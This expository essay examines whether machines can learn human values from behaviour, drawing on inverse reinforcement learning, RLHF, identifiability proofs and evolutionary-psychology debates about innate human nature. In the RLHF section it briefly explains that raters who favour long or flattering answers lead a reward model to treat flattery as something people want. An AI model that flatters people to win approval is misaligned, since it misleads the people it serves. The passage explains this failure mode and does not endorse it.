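# Whether human values can be learned from behaviour without a shared, innate human nature

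## The question and the ideas it rests on

Value learning is the task of working out what a person wants, or judges to be right, from what that person does and says. People do this for one another constantly. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried since about 2000 to get machines to do it, largely because nobody can write down in advance everything a machine ought to care about when it acts for someone. The task is hard because any stretch of behaviour fits many different sets of wants. Evolutionary psychologists think people can still infer one another's wants because they share an evolved human nature, which narrows the possibilities worth considering and limits how far cultures can drift apart. If that is right, a machine without this nature might need a substitute. The opposing view is that a general-purpose learner, such as a large neural network before training, can learn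 what it needs from data despite having no built-in content about human motives.

Suppose a woman leaves her office every morning, walks past the café next door and buys her coffee at another one, ten minutes up a hill. A colleague who notices this will conclude that she likes the second café better. He is probably right, but the walk alone doesn't establish it. He has assumed that she knows the nearer café is open, that the climb takes some effort for her, and that she isn't just following a habit she would be glad to drop. He has also assumed, so naturally that it is easy to miss, that she wants the sort of thing people usually want, like better coffee or a quiet table, and not, for example, to pass an even number of lampposts.

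The psychologists Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues study part of this in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, a paper on how children understand other people's choices. They start from a principle of rational action, that observers expect agents to pursue their goals as efficiently as their situation allows. They propose that observers apply this principle by roughly weighing costs and rewards, in which some things are the same for everybody and others are particular to the person. Hills tire nearly everyone, for example, but a taste for dark roast varies. The colleague has to assume the common part in order to infer the part that varies.

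### From wants to acts

A person's values are what they want or judge right, in the sense that would guide someone acting well on their behalf in a new situation. Engineers also use "value" to mean a numerical estimate of future reward, and Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the two senses aren't always distinguished in technical papers.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define terms that make the colleague's problem precise. A policy is a full description of what an agent does in each situation. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how much the agent wants it. The planner is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's good sense and biases. In symbols, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward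 function and π the policy. An observer can see π but wants to infer R, which requires some assumption about p. The woman's walk could result from a competent planner and a love of the hilltop coffee, or from a planner that acts out of habit and a mild preference for the café next door.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that observing behaviour cannot settle which pair is the true one, even for an observer who favours simple explanations. The observer also needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want, or about what counts as a mistake, that behaviour alone cannot establish. They add that people constantly judge one another irrational and often agree about it, so people must already share some normative assumptions. That seems right, but it doesn't explain where the shared assumptions come from. Two people might share many of them only because they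 grew up in the same town.

Assumptions of this kind are now usually called inductive biases, or priors. The review *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from fit with the examples already seen. Mitchell argued that fit with the examples is never enough to pick a generalisation. Given 2, 4, 6, most people continue with 8, but endlessly many rules produce 2, 4, 6 and then something else. Every learner that goes beyond its data therefore has an inductive bias, including those that engineers describe as general-purpose. Having a bias doesn't guarantee correct predictions, because, as the same review observes, at least one of the generalisations that fit the data will get every new case wrong. Since every such learner has a bias, it is true but almost uninformative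 to say that a learner of values needs one. People disagree about whether that bias has to be about human beings.

### How machines infer wants

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, turns the colleague's guesswork into an algorithm. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible, whereas IRL starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function. A researcher records someone's choices, describes the setting as states, actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and picks a planner. A computer then searches for the reward function that makes the planner's choices best match the recorded ones.

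The simplest planner to pick is a perfect one. Since people make mistakes, many researchers use a noisy one instead, Boltzmann rationality, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list among the field's three standard models. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of how good the action is:

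P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), summing over every action b available in s

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in situation s and choosing as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the hilltop café is worth 2 to the woman, after accounting for effort, and the near one is worth 1. With β = 1, she climbs the hill with probability e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. The probability is about 95% with β = 3 and 50% with β = 0.

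IRL runs this calculation backwards. If the colleague counts 73 climbs in 100 mornings, he can work out only that β times the difference between the cafés is about 1. The difference could be 1 with β = 1, or 10 with β = 0.1, which would describe a woman who cares a great deal about her coffee but is very bad at acting on that preference. If he also assumes that β is positive, he can tell which café she prefers, but not how strongly.

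Boltzmann rationality has some theory behind it. Work that *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises derives it as the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between its options and can spend only so much energy, measured by β, on finding out which is good. The same paper cites uses of the model in explaining how people bet and which parts of an advert they look at. It has odd consequences too. Suppose a second café opens next door, identical to the first. The formula now puts the woman's chance of climbing the hill at 58%, down from 73%, although nobody has offered her anything new. The cause is that the formula keeps the ratio between any two options fixed whatever else is on offer. (Economists know that property as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts it among the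 principles the model violates, but in its standard form the model obeys it, and the obedience is what causes the trouble.)

The method has nonetheless worked at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the largest published application, in which researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The function captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

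Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that shaped ChatGPT and the assistants that came after it. It relies on judgements that developers ask for, where IRL relies on behaviour that somebody happened to record. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the replies, that is, a network that gives any answer a score. Last, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on using human preferences to correct learned simulations of the world, traces the approach to work that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, and the formula at its centre to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, writing in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person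 prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Scores of 2 and 1 give 73% again, because the Bradley-Terry formula is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. Lambert notes that only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Lambert also remarks that people often treat RLHF and IRL as separate subjects, although the underlying problem is the same. The colleague's difficulty also arises in RLHF. Choosing an answer is an act like any other, so if raters reliably favour long or flattering answers for reasons they would reject on reflection, the reward model will record length and flattery as things people want.

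### Innate and learned

In *Innateness in Mind*, a survey of what may be innate in human psychology, the philosopher Carruthers uses "innate" to mean "unlearned". He adopts an account on which learning is any process that extracts information from input according to a set of rules. Innate structure then consists of the psychological features that nearly all humans reliably develop without learning them from experience of a particular culture.

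Some philosophers of biology would rather drop the word "innate". Carruthers reports that Paul Griffiths argued in 2002 that it conflates three ideas: a trait that develops the same way across many environments, a trait that every member of the species has, and a trait that natural selection produced. A trait can have one or two of these properties without the others. Carruthers keeps the word but treats the properties only as evidence that a trait is innate. This matters for arguments about values because a value found everywhere need not be innate, just as the belief that water is wet is universal but not innate.

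Innate traits can also change. People innately dislike bitter tastes but can learn to like them, as coffee drinkers do.

Nativism about a capacity is the view that it rests on innate structure specific to its subject, and empiricism is the view that it rests on general learning from experience. Empiricists accept, as nativists do, that people are born with some means of learning, since learning could not start without one. The two sides disagree about whether those means are few and general or many and specialised, with perhaps one for language and another for understanding other minds. Carruthers is a nativist and leaves the empiricist case largely to other writers, so he is more useful for defining the terms than for judging which side is right.

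### Four places for structure

If learning values takes structure, that structure could be in the people being observed or in the learner. If nearly everyone wants food, company and safety for their children, their behaviour has regularities that a learner can find with no prior idea of human motives. If the structure is in the learner, the colleague can ask himself what would get *him* up that hill, and the answer is useful because his mind works the same way as hers.

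A designer can also write assumptions into the learner, such as Boltzmann rationality. Skalse and Abate describe refinements that researchers have added from psychology, including the finding that people discount a day's delay more heavily when it starts now than when it starts a year from now. The learner can instead acquire its assumptions from other data before it observes the person whose values it is meant to learn. Skalse and Abate mention an attempt to learn the planner this way, which ran into significant practical problems. A language model is a looser example, since before RLHF it has already been trained on an enormous amount of people's writing about why they do things.

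Arguments on both sides slide between these places. Somebody shows that people everywhere have certain motives in common and concludes that a learner must have them too, although the evidence was about the people. Somebody else points to a neural network that predicts human preferences with nothing built in, and concludes that no structure was necessary, when the network's training text came from millions of authors with a great deal in common. The theorem about planners and rewards invites the same slip. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some assumption has to come from outside the behaviour, and that leaves evolution, a programmer and a library all in the running. (The library is the doubtful one. Writing is something people do, so a strict reader could say that text is only more behaviour and needs normative assumptions of its own.)

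### Two standards of success

A learner can succeed by predicting what people will do, or by recovering their values well enough to act on them in new situations. Economists have long worked with a version of this distinction. Rawat and Rust contrast models that only summarise behaviour with models that infer the preferences behind it. Their example is Denmark, which has taxed new cars at one of the world's highest rates for so long that there is little history from which to predict the effect of a cut. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what Danish car owners want and simulated other tax regimes. In the simulation, lowering the tax on cars and raising the tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. A summary of past purchases could not have shown who would be better off.

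Even perfect prediction can fall short of the second standard. Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on human feedback, asks readers to imagine a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He argues that working out what the person wants from this table is still an open problem. If a smoker who has sworn to quit will light another cigarette tomorrow, the table will predict that correctly. But whether a good assistant should help depends on whether the cigarette is a mistake, and the table doesn't include that information. A more accurate model of a person also reproduces the person's errors more accurately, so for any system meant to do better than the people it learns from, the model of human error is what Christiano calls "the main affair". He grants that a crude error model is good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another,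 which fits the success with Google Maps, but he doubts that it would be good enough for designing a city.

Predictions are also easier to check than inferred reward functions. Anyone can check a prediction by waiting to see what the person does. Nobody has access to another person's true reward function, so researchers use simulated people whose rewards they wrote themselves, or ask real people whether they endorse the result. Most of the impressive numbers in this field measure prediction.

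### What the evidence has to settle

The claim that machines need something like human nature in order to learn human values breaks into three questions:

1. Is cultural variation in values bounded, or can a society come to value nearly anything?
2. If there is a bound, is it innate?
3. Does a learner need what is innate in people, in order to learn what they value?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Variation might be bounded because every society faces the same problems, such as raising children and dividing food, and arrives at similar solutions through ordinary learning. Something can also be innate in people without a learner having to share it. The dislike of bitterness is an example. A machine with no sense of taste could learn from restaurant reviews which dishes people find too bitter, and probably which people have come to like them. It is much less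 obvious whether loyalty, fairness or shame can also be learned from the outside.

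## The argument that culture can be learned only by minds with a common design

A newborn doesn't know a word of the local language or what anyone nearby would find rude, yet within a few years she has learned most of this, largely by watching people who weren't trying to teach her. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, a long essay that became a founding text of evolutionary psychology, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argue that she can work out what is particular to the local culture only because her mind shares a design with the minds of the adults around her. If they are right, a learner without that design would be unable to start learning the culture.

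### The view they attacked

Tooby and Cosmides argued against what they call the Standard Social Science Model. According to this model, infants are much the same everywhere, while adults differ profoundly from one society to the next. Its proponents reason that something constant can't explain something that varies, so human nature can't explain the content of adult minds. That content must come from the surrounding society, and nature supplies little more than a capacity to absorb it. Tooby and Cosmides trace the position to Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, and treat the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz as a leading modern spokesman.

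Tooby and Cosmides themselves report that Geertz dismissed the blank slate as a view "which no one of any seriousness holds". He thought that people had evolved to depend on culture, so that someone who grew up without any would be helpless. He also thought that people acquire a particular culture, not culture in general, and become competent adults by becoming competent Javanese or Moroccans. His best-known illustration, taken from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, has two boys whose right eyelids contract, one because of a twitch and the other because he is winking at a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both, and only someone who knows the local code for winking can tell them apart. Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, explain that for Geertz such meanings exist in public, between people, and don't reduce to anybody's mental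 states.

The wink is a good example of how little behaviour reveals by itself, and Tooby and Cosmides could accept it. They also accept that infants everywhere have the same basic design, that genes don't explain why societies differ, and that humans evolved to use culture. They admit that their sketch distorts real differences among the people it groups together. But they ask how anyone learns the code, and they reject the inference that whatever varies between societies must be socially learned.

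### Evoked and transmitted culture

To show what is wrong with that inference, they ask readers to imagine that aliens have replaced all humans with identical jukeboxes. Each holds thousands of songs and plays one determined by its location, the date and the time. All the jukeboxes in Rio play one song, and all those in Beijing play another. If somebody moves a jukebox from Rio to Beijing, it starts playing the Beijing song. An observer would see similarities within groups, differences between them and fashions that change over the years, even though no jukebox has learned anything from another.

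Tooby and Cosmides call differences of this kind evoked culture. The same psychology responds differently to different conditions, as when hunter-gatherer groups differ in their attitudes to sharing because their food supplies differ. Transmitted culture consists of the ideas and values that people pick up from one another. Tooby and Cosmides dislike the word "transmitted", though, because the learner mostly has to reconstruct what other people think from what they do. The two kinds also interact. A drought might make a new idea about sharing appeal to everybody, and the idea would then spread by ordinary learning.

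A learner who knew the common psychology and the local conditions could predict evoked differences in values even for a society nobody had visited, but would have to observe the society to learn transmitted ones. Tooby and Cosmides don't estimate how much of culture is evoked and how much is transmitted, and their thought experiment shows only that people in one place *could* come to be alike without social learning. They call the jukebox an extreme case and grant that a large body of transmitted culture remains. Migration also suggests this, because the jukebox changes its song on arrival in a new place, whereas people who emigrate as adults often keep their religion, cooking and manners for life.

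Some cases fit neither label well. Nettle and Heintz mention that chairs in Japan are lower than European ones, so people there sit closer to the ground without having learned to do so from other people. The furniture evokes the habit, but earlier members of the same society made the furniture.

### The metaculture argument

The core of the essay concerns transmitted culture, and it starts from the fact that a child cannot see what she has to learn. Suppose Mary walks to a water fountain. Even a young child will explain that Mary is thirsty and thinks there is water in it. Both the thirst and the thought are invisible. Infinitely many other theories would account for the walk equally well, and psychologists, Tooby and Cosmides remark, have come up with plenty of them. Experience therefore doesn't force anyone to explain conduct by beliefs and desires, yet people everywhere do. They conclude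 that human minds must impose this reading on what they observe. (The first half of this reasoning resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and the philosopher W. V. Quine had made a related point about translation in 1960.)

Learning words raises the same difficulty. When an adult points at a cup and says "cup", the child could take the word to mean the handle, the porcelain, a cup on a saucer, the tea, or only this particular cup. Tooby and Cosmides cite the psychologist Ellen Markman, who proposed that children bring two assumptions to word learning. Under the whole object assumption, a new word refers to a whole object rather than a part of it or its material. Under the taxonomic assumption, the word also refers to other things of the same type. Together, these assumptions rule out most of the wrong guesses.

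Such assumptions help only if they match what the adults mean. A child who assumed that words named whole objects would get every word wrong if the adults were naming textures. So the child's interpretations must agree with the adults' before she has learned anything from them. Since she is new to the culture, it can't have produced this agreement, and Tooby and Cosmides infer that the agreement comes from the design she shares with the adults. They extend the argument from words to imitation, cooperation and the reading of faces. When somebody looks frightened, for example, an onlooker searches for a danger and considers snakes before flowers.

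Metaculture is their name for what all human groups have in common. It includes the universal design of the mind and the regularities that arise when people with that design live together in a world with recurring features. People everywhere have children, fall ill, form coalitions, compete, and look towards whatever interests them.

Tooby and Cosmides argue that cultures can vary only because universal mental machinery makes the variations learnable. This is nearly the opposite of what many social scientists had supposed, that the more is universal, the less room is left for culture. They cite anthropologists' ability to understand other cultures as evidence, a point they borrow from the anthropologist Dan Sperber. Geertz could learn which eyelid movements were winks in Java only because he and the Javanese already took most of the same things for granted.

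A child with no inductive bias could not learn a culture, so the newborn must bring something, but it is doubtful that what she brings has to be about people. A visual system that picks out things whose parts move together would lead her to take "cup" to mean the whole cup rather than its handle, even if she knew nothing about speakers or their intentions. Child and adult might then agree because both have lived among solid objects. The child can also correct a wrong guess. If she takes "cup" to mean porcelain, she will run into trouble as soon as someone hands her a paper cup and calls it a cup. The argument requires some agreement at the beginning but does not establish how much, and ordinary learning could build a good deal on a small start.

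Tooby and Cosmides (1990) make a similar leap in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. They argue that every learned procedure depends on a previous one, so the chain has to end in something innate, which is hard to dispute. But they then say that a girl who learns how girls behave by watching her parents needs an innate mechanism specialised for the purpose, since she might otherwise copy her father. A girl with only a general ability to learn could also work out that she should copy her mother, because everybody calls her a girl and praises her when she acts like one.

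Tooby and Cosmides compare the child to a cryptographer, who can break a code because she knows beforehand which messages are likely. The comparison is awkward for their argument because the cryptographer learned what to expect from other messages, such as that "e" is the most common letter in English or that a weather station reports every morning. An infant has no earlier messages to learn from, so the argument has force for infants, but a machine could have billions. Tooby and Cosmides could reply that the cryptographer understood those other messages as a human being who already had the metaculture. Researchers can test whether a learner without it could have learned as much from the same messages.

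### Could the mechanism learn the task at all?

They proposed a test of that kind, the solvability criterion. A researcher specifies a task that people routinely manage and the information they have when they learn it. The researcher then describes a proposed mechanism in enough detail to trace what it would do, and checks whether it could succeed. A mechanism that couldn't succeed isn't the one people use. The test can eliminate a whole family of theories at once, whereas experiments usually eliminate them one at a time.

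Tooby and Cosmides's main example is grammar. In 1957 the behaviourist B. F. Skinner published *Verbal Behavior*, which explained language by the same principles of reward he had used to explain the behaviour of pigeons and rats. The linguist Noam Chomsky spelled out the mechanisms Skinner assumed, asked whether they could produce the sentences people produce, and concluded that they could not. Later researchers, including Steven Pinker, asked the same question about how children learn. Tooby and Cosmides conclude from this work that the grammar four-year-olds master is too richly structured for "any known general-purpose mechanism operating in real time". They add that the neural networks of the 1980s couldn't properly learn even the English past tense. Children, they argue, must therefore have an innate device for acquiring language.

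Large language models now produce grammatical sentences in dozens of languages, although their engineers gave them no rules of grammar, only a general architecture and the task of predicting the next word in large amounts of text. Piantadosi concludes in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023) that a general learner can discover syntax from examples and that the case for innate grammatical principles has failed.

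Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in the *New York Times* in March 2023 that children can acquire only languages of the human sort, whereas a language model would learn humanly impossible languages just as easily. Its success with real languages would therefore be no evidence about the human mind. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this by training small models on English and on distorted versions of it, including some with shuffled words and one that placed a grammatical marker exactly four words after the verb. The models learned real English more readily. But when Ziv and colleagues (2025) tried more languages and more distortions in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, GPT-2 learned most of the impossible versions as easily as the real ones. On that evidence, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull may be right that language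 models don't favour human languages, at least for models of that size.

Another objection concerns the amount of data. A child typically hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), or some 150,000 times as much. The solvability criterion requires a mechanism to succeed with the information that people have, so a model that needs 150,000 childhoods of text doesn't meet it. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest held since 2023, is for models trained on at most 100 million words. The better entries are good at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but they may still miss rarer constructions. *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) examined sentences like "Which report did you file without reading?", where the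 report is both what the person filed and what she didn't read. Networks trained on a child's amount of text did not master the pattern. One of them improved considerably when the researchers added examples of it, which suggests that ordinary text contains too few.

The claim that a general-purpose mechanism can't learn grammar is no longer credible, but it is still an open question whether one can learn it from a child's experience. That question matters more for explaining how children learn. Whether such a mechanism can learn grammar at all matters more for building machines, because a machine doesn't have to learn from only what one child hears.

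The result for grammar may not hold for values, though. Tooby and Cosmides favour grammar as a test case because speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical. They concede that nobody could have run the test on religion, marriage or politics, because there was no unambiguous description of what people do in those areas. Values lack such a description too. A model that reliably produces sentences speakers accept has more or less learned the grammar, because being grammatical is little more than being acceptable to speakers. But reliably predicting what people do or say about right and wrong may not be enough to learn what would be good for them. For example, a model could predict that a smoker who has sworn to quit will keep smoking without having learned that quitting would be better for the smoker.

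### Rival accounts of the learner

The main alternative within evolutionary theory comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, and later Joseph Henrich, who treat culture as a second system of inheritance alongside the genes. In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, Boyd and Richerson agree with Tooby and Cosmides that all learning, including learning from others, needs "an information-rich innate psychology". They describe the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's work among the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon, whose children have to learn that there are ghosts but don't have to learn that ghosts can see and want things. Boyd and Richerson's neighbours in California believe in angels, and use the same innate psychology to fill in the rest. But Fang ghosts want to harm the living and angels generally don't, so even if children innately assume that spirits have wants, somebody still has to tell them what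 those wants are.

Boyd and Richerson argue that most of culture has no author whose mind would explain it. They are answering Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists, who, they say, think culture is like a library, which stores books but doesn't write them, so anyone who wants to understand the books should study the minds of the people who wrote them. Boyd and Richerson's counterexample is the compass. Chinese diviners set polished magnetite spoons on smooth surfaces. Sailors later floated magnetised needles on water and then mounted them on pins. Europeans attached a card with 32 points, and compass makers learned to place iron balls nearby to cancel the magnetism of the ship. No one person devised the whole design, and a complete account of human psychology wouldn't predict it.

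To benefit from such a history, a learner has to accept much that she doesn't understand. Henrich (2015), in *The Secret of Our Success*, describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, then leave it to stand for days before baking it. Boiling would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but it would leave enough poison to cause harm over the years. A girl who skipped every step whose purpose she couldn't see would slowly poison her family. Inferring what people want from what they do can also go wrong in this case. An observer who didn't know about the cyanide, and who assumed that the women chose the most efficient means to their ends, might conclude that they grated the root because they enjoyed it.

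Boyd and Richerson think that people who mostly accept what their society does as sensible and proper will sometimes acquire beliefs that harm them, and that natural selection can't remove this credulity without also removing its benefit. The mechanism need not be limited to beliefs about roots. If children learn values in the same way, a society's values could move some distance from those that evolved motives alone would favour, although motives such as hunger or love of one's children would presumably keep pulling them back.

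The psychologist Cecilia Heyes challenges Tooby and Cosmides on their own example, the ability to read minds. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she argues that people learn to read minds much as they learn to read print, from others who already can. On her account, humans inherit little more than a tendency in infancy to attend to faces and voices, an unusual tolerance for company, and a powerful general ability to learn. If she is right, people everywhere talk about beliefs and desires because such talk is old and useful. Some of the best evidence comes from deaf people in Nicaragua, who began to create a new sign language in the late 1970s. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), Pyers and Senghas found that adults from the first generation of signers, who had few signs for mental states, were worse than younger signers at predicting what a person with a mistaken belief would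 do. The older signers improved as they learned those signs.

That is hard to reconcile with a mechanism that matures by itself in early childhood. But the test measured understanding of false beliefs, and someone can fail it and still know what other people want, as those adults probably did after living with families and friends for more than twenty years. A learner of values needs to understand desires more than beliefs, and Heyes has less evidence about desires. She also faces the infant's problem, since a child must understand something of what its teachers want before they can teach it to talk about minds.

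Carruthers takes a middle position, on which human nature is "culture-enabling nature". He proposes that innate biases guide learning from other people, and that emotional learning mechanisms let children acquire their culture's values quickly. A mechanism can be innate even when what it learns is not. Carruthers describes a desert ant that wanders until it finds food and then heads straight for its nest, because it has kept track of its turns and steps. The direction of home is new on every trip, but the ant never had to learn how to keep track of it. Values could work the same way. A girl whose relatives recoil from pork may come to find it disgusting, though she would have liked it if she had grown up in another family. Nobody could deduce her disgust from human nature alone, but someone who knew the mechanism would know to look at how her relatives react to pork.

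These accounts differ less than their tone suggests, and Nettle and Heintz argue that evolutionary and cultural explanation shouldn't compete. Everyone who learns a song, a word or a rule changes it slightly in reconstructing it, and because people share human tastes and habits of thought, these small biases add up. If a custom starts some distance from the form that people find most natural, and each generation closes 2% of the remaining gap, about 36% of the gap is left after fifty generations. If each generation closes 0.1%, about 95% is left, and the custom will mostly reflect local history. Both cases are consistent with an evolved psychology. Nettle and Heintz accept that psychology might produce nearly the same result everywhere in some areas and hardly constrain anything in others, and their approach excludes only the idea that it is irrelevant from the outset. That makes the approach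 easy to accept, but it also means that the metaculture argument can't settle how far values vary, because although cultures have to be learnable by human beings, an enormous range of moral systems might be.

### From shared genes to alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays helped start the field of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want), gives a genetic argument that human minds share a common design. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an adaptation that needs six genes, each carried by one person in ten. If the genes are independent, the chance of having all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The complete adaptation would almost never appear, so natural selection could not favour it. A complex adaptation can evolve only if nearly everyone already has the earlier genes on which each new gene depends. Yudkowsky concludes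 that complex adaptations in a sexually reproducing species "are necessarily universal", apart from differences between the sexes.

Tooby and Cosmides had made the same argument in 1990, but allowed for more variety. They note that no two stomachs have exactly the same size or shape, but all have the same basic plan, and the same should be true of minds. They expect genetic differences between people to be mainly quantitative.

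One reader objected under Yudkowsky's post that the first gene doesn't need to be nearly universal before selection can favour the second. If a fifth of the population has the first gene, selection for the second is five times weaker than if everyone had it, which may still be enough. That seems correct, and it weakens the claim from "necessarily" to "usually". The weaker conclusion still holds reasonably well, because each rare gene multiplies the odds against anyone having the complete set.

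A shared design implies less about people's values than one might hope. Even if the machinery for pity and loyalty is universal, people can differ in how strongly they feel each, and many moral disagreements are about that difference. Identical motives can also produce opposed wants, as when two parents who love their children in the same way each want the last place at a school for their own child. The genetic argument also doesn't limit culture. When a reader asked whether it held for ideas, the reply, apparently from Yudkowsky himself, was that it doesn't, because people can change many parts of an idea or an artefact at once.

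Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with how people misread machines. People assume without checking that a new acquaintance can feel joy, which works because other people have the same emotions. The assumption fails for a mind that didn't evolve. He complained about films that make this mistake, in which a coldly logical AI loses its temper under stress and makes an angry face.

A machine that lacks human motives can't work out why the woman climbs the hill by considering what would make it do the same, so it needs information about human motives in some other form. But if Yudkowsky is right that humans share a basic design, the task also becomes easier, because what the machine learns about that design from one person applies to almost everyone else. It can then combine evidence from millions of lives and study the woman closely only for what is peculiar to her.

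## What mathematics shows about inferring wants from behaviour

Computer scientists have proved that the same behaviour can fit many different sets of wants. They study identifiability, which is whether unlimited data would leave only one possible answer. An observer with unlimited data knows exactly how often someone takes each action in every situation observed, so any remaining ambiguity isn't caused by too small a sample. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, some disappears when the observer watches the person in more places, and some remains however long anyone watches.

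### When the person makes no mistakes

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) shows that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants, even if the observer knows that the person always chooses the best available action. A reward function that gives zero to everything makes every way of behaving equally good, so a woman who climbs the hill for her coffee every morning could be choosing optimally even if she wanted nothing at all.

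Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result: a reward function R makes the observed policy π optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and P_a contains the same probabilities for someone who takes action a. I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step the person has to wait for it. The condition means that the person could not gain by taking action a once and then returning to the old policy. A reward of zero in every state always meets this condition, and so do many other reward functions. To choose among them, Ng and Russell preferred rewards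 that are zero in most states and that make the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This is a sensible inductive bias, but there is no evidence for it in the data.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, also leaves the best choices unchanged. Amin and Singh compare this to quoting a price in cents instead of dollars. The ambiguity is harmless for one person, but it would matter if a machine had to weigh one person's wants against another's, because the data contain no common unit for comparing them.

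Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described it in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 10 at a bench halfway up the hill and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9. The new reward function gives the woman 9 extra points for reaching the bench and takes away 10 when she leaves it. She leaves one step after arriving, so the loss counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9 when she is deciding whether to go there. The gain and loss cancel, so her best route doesn't change. An observer can't tell whether she is glad to reach the bench and sorry to leave it, or doesn't care about it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the best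 policy in every environment.

### What more environments can settle

Amin and Singh asked how much ambiguity an observer could remove by changing the environment. They imagined an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may want only x, or it may also like a square y, though less, and pass through y when that adds no steps. An observer can distinguish these explanations by rearranging the walls. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, which shows that it wants y and gives some indication of how much.

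Experimenters who could build any environment they liked could recover an agent's whole reward function with a short procedure. They would first have the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at once, to find its favourite and least favourite. Then, for each remaining state, they would offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjust the odds until the agent was nearly indifferent. If that happened at a 70% chance of the best state and a 30% chance of the worst, the remaining state would be worth about 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In simulated mazes with 100 squares and a top reward of 10, the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square, and repeated experiments did much better.

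This procedure leaves two ambiguities. The unit and zero point remain arbitrary, and a reward of zero for everything still fits every observation. Amin and Singh exclude the zero reward by assuming that the agent wants something, which is hard to dispute when the agent is a person. They also assume that rewards depend only on where the agent is, which rules out potential shaping. If people can also care about moves, such as reaching or leaving a bench, the ambiguity from shaping returns. The shaped and unshaped rewards then lead to the same best choices in every possible town, provided the woman discounts the future at the same rate in all of them.

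Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider people who choose by the Boltzmann formula. The noise is useful, because the frequency with which someone picks the second-best option indicates how close it comes to the best. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows how noisy the person is, which also settles the unit. Even so, for any function v that gives a number to each state, there is a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly:

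f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s), summing over every next state s′

Here λ is the noise level (1/β in the earlier notation), T gives the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and v is the reward the person expects from each state onwards. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each state must add up to one, so 100 remain free. This happens because people choose an action partly for itself and partly for what it leads to, and the observer sees only the combined effect. For example, someone who visits the dentist might enjoy the visit or might want healthy teeth next year.

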